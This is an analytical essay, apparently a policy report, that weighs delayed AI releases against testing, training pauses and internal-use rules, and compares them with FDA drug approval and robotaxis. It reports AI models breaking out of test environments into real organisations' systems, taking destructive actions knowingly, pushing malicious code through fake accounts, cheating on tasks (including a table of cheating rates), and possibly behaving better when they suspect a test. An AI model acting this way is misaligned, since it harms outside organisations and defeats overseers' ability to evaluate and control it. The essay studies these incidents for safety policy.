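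Vetted defenders had first received Mythos 5 almost seven weeks earlier. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of transgressing at the time.

If Anthropic had waited seven weeks, AISI could have run its test before release and shown how far this recklessness could go, which would have been useful to know. The delay would not have spared the developer who received the malicious code, because the test itself caused the incident.

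Anthropic had a similar problem with Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet, and Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of the models was an internal research version that Anthropic never meant to release, so delaying release would not have prevented its break-in.

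### Why counts are not rates

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of opportunities for one. Incident records seldom contain either number in full. Suppose developers report 10 AI-assisted crimes in one year and 20 in the next. If they detected a quarter of all cases in the first year and half in the second, the true number was 40 in both years. If four times as many people also used AI in the second year, the rate per user fell by three-quarters while the reported count doubled.

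Even a small, carefully documented test can produce very different numbers. In the UK test, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which it described as a few connected behaviours. They came from 10 of its 122 test runs, or 8%. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of those 10 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of the model's 43 runs, compared with about 1% for the other six models together. None of these percentages applies to ordinary customers, who use models with the safeguards on and seldom ask them to attack anything.

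The number of incidents found also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found the three break-ins. In August it found relevant records that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first stage of that search flagged only 9.2 million records as showing possible signs of internet access. A model without access could not have broken into anything outside, so four break-ins in 481 million records understates how often models broke in when they could have.

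A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz is grateful for the disclosures but notes that Anthropic found the break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented dozens more.

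Laws could make the records more complete. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence, partly through incident reports. Regulators would still need to know how much people used each model before they could calculate incident rates from those reports.

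The record of past releases is even weaker evidence about catastrophes. When something has not happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. If developers had released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe, the chance per release could still be as high as 5%. Future models will also be more capable than past ones, so their chance of causing a catastrophe could be higher still.

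### Pauses in training

Both companies paused some training in response to the July incidents. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI also said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Its new monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

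Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks by trial and error and gets rewards for success. The pause lasted several weeks. During it, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a training environment, and by the end of August it had resumed most of the paused training. The company also paused some tests. AISI paused its most dangerous tests until about 1 October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

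A training pause can address causes of harm that a release delay does not. A model rewarded for cheating on badly designed tasks may learn to cheat elsewhere. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly.

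The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can cause this kind of behaviour, but it does not prove that flawed training caused the July incidents. Anthropic thinks other causes contributed. For example, in the Irregular test, Claude was told that it had no internet access, which may have led it to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

An earlier pause gives a better idea of what extra time can achieve. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for cheating, broken tasks or other faults, and repaired them before using them again. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features.

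Unlike most delays, that month produced repairs that outsiders could in principle count. But people tend to use a pause to address dangers they already know about, and this one did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic admits that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty environments, and that its security effort had neglected evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

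Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that neither company was stopping altogether. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised decisions. He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents.

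### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic did not pause its own use of frontier models. Axios reported in August that Anthropic staff were using both Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 for coding, agentic work and data generation.

Model 2's lead over the models available outside Anthropic depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's index of general capability, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could replace the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic may have built Model 2 mainly for internal work, in which case the public lost little by not having it. But a developer that uses such a model to automate its own research can improve its next model faster.

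A release delay can widen this gap. Suppose employees normally get each model six weeks before the public does. If the developer delays a release by another six weeks while continuing its research, employees will be 12 weeks ahead. Each week also matters more than it used to. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a 12-week lead would be worth about as much on those tasks as a 24-week lead was in the earlier period.

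Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers several ways in which a misaligned model, one that pursues the wrong goals, could cause a catastrophe, and judges this more likely to happen through the company's own use than through customers' use. Employees give models access to training systems and research code, which customers cannot reach. The risk of misuse by criminals comes mostly after release, because most criminals have to wait until a model is on sale.

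Employees also use models before the developer has corrected their faults. Nearly all the severe incidents with Claude Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and Anthropic described the final version as "greatly improved". Delaying release until faults are corrected protects customers, but not the company's own systems, which have already been exposed to the worse versions.

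Outsiders find it much harder to check an internal model than a public one. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), and it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But it also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning about the speed of that research, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Public users find faults in the models they use, but they could not have supplied this evidence because they don't see how a company does its research.

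People who worry mainly about misaligned models inside AI companies therefore have little reason to ask for delayed releases. Rules about internal use, such as limits on what agents can access or a waiting period before using a new model to help train the next one, would reduce that danger more directly.

### Whether more testing would help

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving employees and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. With a rule requiring at least two months of testing, testers might therefore find abilities they would miss in a few days, at least in a model like GPT-4.

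Much of the testing no longer depends on how long it lasts, because developers can run thousands of tests at the same time. They often need more computing power instead. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Its results kept improving up to the largest computing budget AISI tried, and AISI expected a larger budget to reveal more. The number of attempts matters too. If a model had only a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, ten attempts would miss the ability 60% of the time, but 100 attempts would miss it less than 1% of the time.

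More attempts help little if the tests are too easy. Before Mythos 5 came out, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of its abilities. METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to find it. Six weeks might be enough to write some of them, but METR could write most such tasks before it had the model, without delaying any release.

Some evidence appears only after release. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it judged that the company had not adequately shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, partly because the company relied on a small survey of employees. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had since supported that conclusion and nobody had reported that the model was automating a whole field of research. During a long private delay, the public could not have used the model,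 so the absence of such reports would not have been evidence of low risk.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was probably low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Spending longer on the same methods would not answer this criticism. Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report.

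Models often suspect that they are being tested, which is a growing problem because a model that behaves well because it expects a test may behave differently at work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

More testing would not remove this bias. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of them (10% of the remaining 4%). Running ten times as many tests would give a more precise estimate of that 0.4%, but the rate in real use could still be up to 25 times as high. Researchers could examine only the tests in which the model showed no suspicion, which would work if models always revealed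 their suspicions, but they may not.

The example assumes the worst, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise. Nobody knows how much the suspicion changes behaviour. In simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, eWeek reported. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Customers got a much safer model if training explains the drop, but they may have got one that is only better at recognising tests if awareness explains it.

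More realistic tests could help settle this. AISI built a tool that imitates the working conditions of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models suspected a test much less often with it than with an older tool. When AISI tested Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for sabotage of safety research, it still could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Extra weeks would help if researchers spent them making the tests more realistic, but repeating tests that the model could already recognise would add almost nothing.

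Testers also need access to the model. Anthropic excluded AISI from pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A later release would not have helped AISI test Mythos 5.1 unless Anthropic had also given it access.

### Differences between models on sale at the same time

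Gray Swan, a security company, began publishing the results of its own safety tests in early December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the share of runs across 25 scenarios in which an AI agent cheated on its task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
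| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. A rule that delayed every model by six weeks would treat the two alike, although Grok 4.7 seems to need the extra work far more. A rule based on test results would hold back only the models that failed, but it would also encourage developers to train for that test.

The company is not a reliable guide either, because Google made both the third-best model in the table and the worst. The tracker also does not record how long each developer tested its model before release, so the figures can't show that longer testing reduces cheating.

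These results suggest that a developer can reduce cheating quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate in METR's tests, and less than six months later a newer OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's. The two organisations used different tasks, and the newer model may have been better at noticing that it was being tested. But if most of the improvement is real, OpenAI achieved it between one release and the next, while customers were already using Sol.

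## Lessons from medicines and self-driving cars

When Sacks warned of "a DMV for AI", Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. Neither estimated how much good or harm such rules do. Researchers have estimated this for medicines and self-driving cars.

### Faster drug approval

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and works. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications within six to ten months. The fees pay for more reviewers, who can do the same work sooner, but the deadlines may lead reviewers to check less. When the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still has to wait for approval.

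Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. They called this an "extreme upper bound" because they attributed every safety withdrawal to the Act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

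Philipson and colleagues calculated the life-years saved from an estimated gain of $14 billion to $31 billion, not from a count of patients who lived longer. Their conversion works out at $100,000 per life-year. Drug makers received $7 billion to $11 billion of the gain, and patients and other consumers received $7 billion to $20 billion. The consumers' share would be worth 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, and the lower end of that range is not far above the 56,000 lost.

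The 56,000 figure may also be much too low, despite the cautious assumptions behind it. It relies on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. The calculation attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 until 2004, when it was withdrawn because it caused heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005) instead compared Californian patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers, and scaled up the difference to the whole country. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks.

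If 44% of those were fatal and each death took away 16.2 years of life, even the lower estimate implies about 39,000 deaths and 627,000 lost life-years. That is twice as many life-years as the largest estimate of the gain from faster approval. Sandra Kweder of the FDA objected that these deaths were the output of a model built on assumptions and "not real deaths".

It is also unclear how many of the deaths a slower review would have prevented. Suppose the FDA had approved Vioxx six months later. If the evidence of heart attacks came from a study that would have finished in 2004 anyway, patients would have avoided about six months of harm out of five years. If the evidence came from watching patients who took the drug, the withdrawal might also have come six months later, and the delay would have prevented almost none of the deaths. A slower review would have prevented all of them only if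 it had revealed the danger before approval.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues looked for signs of haste in the FDA's drug approvals. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market.

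FDA officials disputed the data and said their own analysis did not support the link. Carpenter and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they corrected the data, and they reported it again in a longer study in 2012. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so reclassifying a handful can change the result a lot.

Even a solid link would not prove that haste caused the problems, because reviewers may leave the hardest decisions until last. In a hypothetical set of 100 drugs, 80 are straightforward and have a 1% chance of later withdrawal, while 20 are difficult and have a 5% chance. If reviewers approve 60 straightforward drugs early, and the other 20 along with all the difficult ones just before the deadline, the late group will have a withdrawal rate of 3%, three times that of the early group, even though nobody rushed. Drugs approved soon after the deadline are a better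 comparison than those approved early, because difficult applications also tend to run late.

### Waiting for safer cars

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) asked how safe self-driving cars should be before people can buy them. They compared selling the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND, the research organisation that produced the study, describes two of the scenarios in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

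| | Sell at 10% safer | Wait until about 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The 20-year wait costs 520,000 lives, an average of 500 a week.

Releasing imperfect self-driving cars early saves many lives mainly because it brings forward the time when the cars are much safer and widely used. The early cars themselves account for very few of the lives saved. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 10% of miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent roughly 37,000 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 370 deaths a year. If they covered 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would prevent about 26,600.

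It does so partly by assuming that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, because their software learns from experience. In the table, early release makes the cars 90% safer five years sooner. The argument for early release would hold without this assumption, because a car that is safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day. The assumption would matter far more if the car were less safe than a human driver at first.

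Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios, and releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives over the long term in all of them. But RAND explains that users supply the assumptions about how quickly the cars will spread and improve, and the model only calculates the resulting deaths. The results therefore show that the conclusion holds across many assumptions, but they don't establish whether any of those assumptions is right.

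Kalra thought the right standard for releasing self-driving cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect, because a crash might cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry. Kalra disclosed being married to a co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. RAND says that neither the spouse nor the companies involved influenced the report.

### Robotaxis on the road

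Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, instead introduced driverless taxis one city at a time. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company raises the human figures to account for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

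An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a large reduction in crashes. The institute is a research group funded by car insurers. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had.

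| City | All police-reportable crashes, to 2024 (IIHS) | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

The columns count different crashes over different periods, and Austin contributed few miles to the first column. Waymo also adjusts for the streets its cars use. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) cites research showing that an early San Francisco service, after its commercial launch, operated in areas with a crash risk more than 30% above the county average. If the IIHS figure for that city needed the same correction, the reduction would grow from 35% to 50%.

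Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal injuries per 100 million miles, according to Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, their true rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, only slightly below the human rate.

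Waymo's record weakens the argument that a company must release a technology to millions of customers to learn how to make it safe. Its cars became much safer than human drivers with a fleet that numbered only 4,488 in November 2026. However, they had to drive tens of millions of miles on public roads to get there.

A good average can also hide particular faults. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of its cars drove into a construction zone on Highway 101. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that nobody was hurt, but the problem had recurred despite earlier corrections. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second time that year it had halted them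 in California. The safety data could not have been much help in predicting the problem, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways.

Repairs do not always work. Federal investigators are checking whether Waymo's cars still pass stopped school buses after a 2025 software recall meant to prevent it (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

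### Where the comparison with AI holds

Both industries keep looking for faults after release, and regulators can respond to a fault without withdrawing the whole product. California, for example, barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue. A developer can similarly restrict one ability of a hosted model.

Monitoring safety also requires knowing how much a system is used. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and no other company publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said that the present system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. AI incident reports also lack usage data, which developers could provide by publishing how many tasks their models carry out.

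In all three industries, the people harmed by delay are hard to identify. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people by 2009 and that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 Americans by 2017. Investigators can name the people killed by airbags, but most of those saved are known only through statistical estimates. Nobody can name the people who would have lived if airbags had arrived five years sooner, or the company that a withheld AI model would have protected from an attack.

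Drug regulators and AI developers have opposite incentives about speed. An FDA official who approves a dangerous drug may face a public inquiry, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it existed, so the official has a reason to be slow. An AI developer notices the sales it loses with each week of delay and pays for only part of the harm from a bad release. Evidence that the FDA was too cautious is therefore a poor guide to whether AI developers are.

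Deadlines could lead to rushed AI reviews too. The FDA can keep a drug off the market after a deadline has passed, but testers in the US government's voluntary AI reviews can't stop a developer from going ahead while they still have doubts. Those testers would therefore have more reason to rush than FDA reviewers do. Paying for more testers would speed up reviews without that pressure, as the FDA's fees did.

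### Where it breaks down

A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and they can weigh the risk with their doctor. Self-driving cars are closer to AI in this respect, because they can hit a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. But a crash usually involves a few people, while a criminal with a capable model could attack thousands of organisations that have never used it. Philipson and colleagues compare what drug users gain with what they lose, and a similar estimate for AI would miss most of this harm.

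Researchers can compare drugs by counting deaths and heart attacks, and cars by counting crashes per mile. Even for cars, RAND noted in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell, before wide use, whether a particular model of car had reached a given level of safety. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety, so if a new model cheats less often than its predecessor but is more useful to a hacker, researchers have no standard way to judge whether it is safer overall.

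The simplest argument for releasing self-driving cars early is that they replace more dangerous human drivers. This argument does not apply to frontier AI, because a new model usually replaces an older one that may be less able to do harm.

Medicines stay the same for years, so evidence about them stays relevant. If a developer released a new AI model every three months, two or three successors would appear during a typical FDA review. IIHS published its study about 18 months after the last crash it covered, and in that time the same developer would have released six models. Waymo's software also changes, but its task stays the same, so researchers can still compare crash rates before and after an update. New AI models take on new tasks, which last year's safety record doesn't cover.

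The drug and car studies both add up gains and losses over many years, so later gains can make up for early mistakes. Makers can stop most of the harm once they find it. Merck withdrew Vioxx, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and in the economic models of extinction nobody survives to enjoy the later gains. Neither study included a loss of that kind, so the 520,000 lives lost by waiting for safer cars are weak evidence about how long to hold back a model that might cause such a loss.
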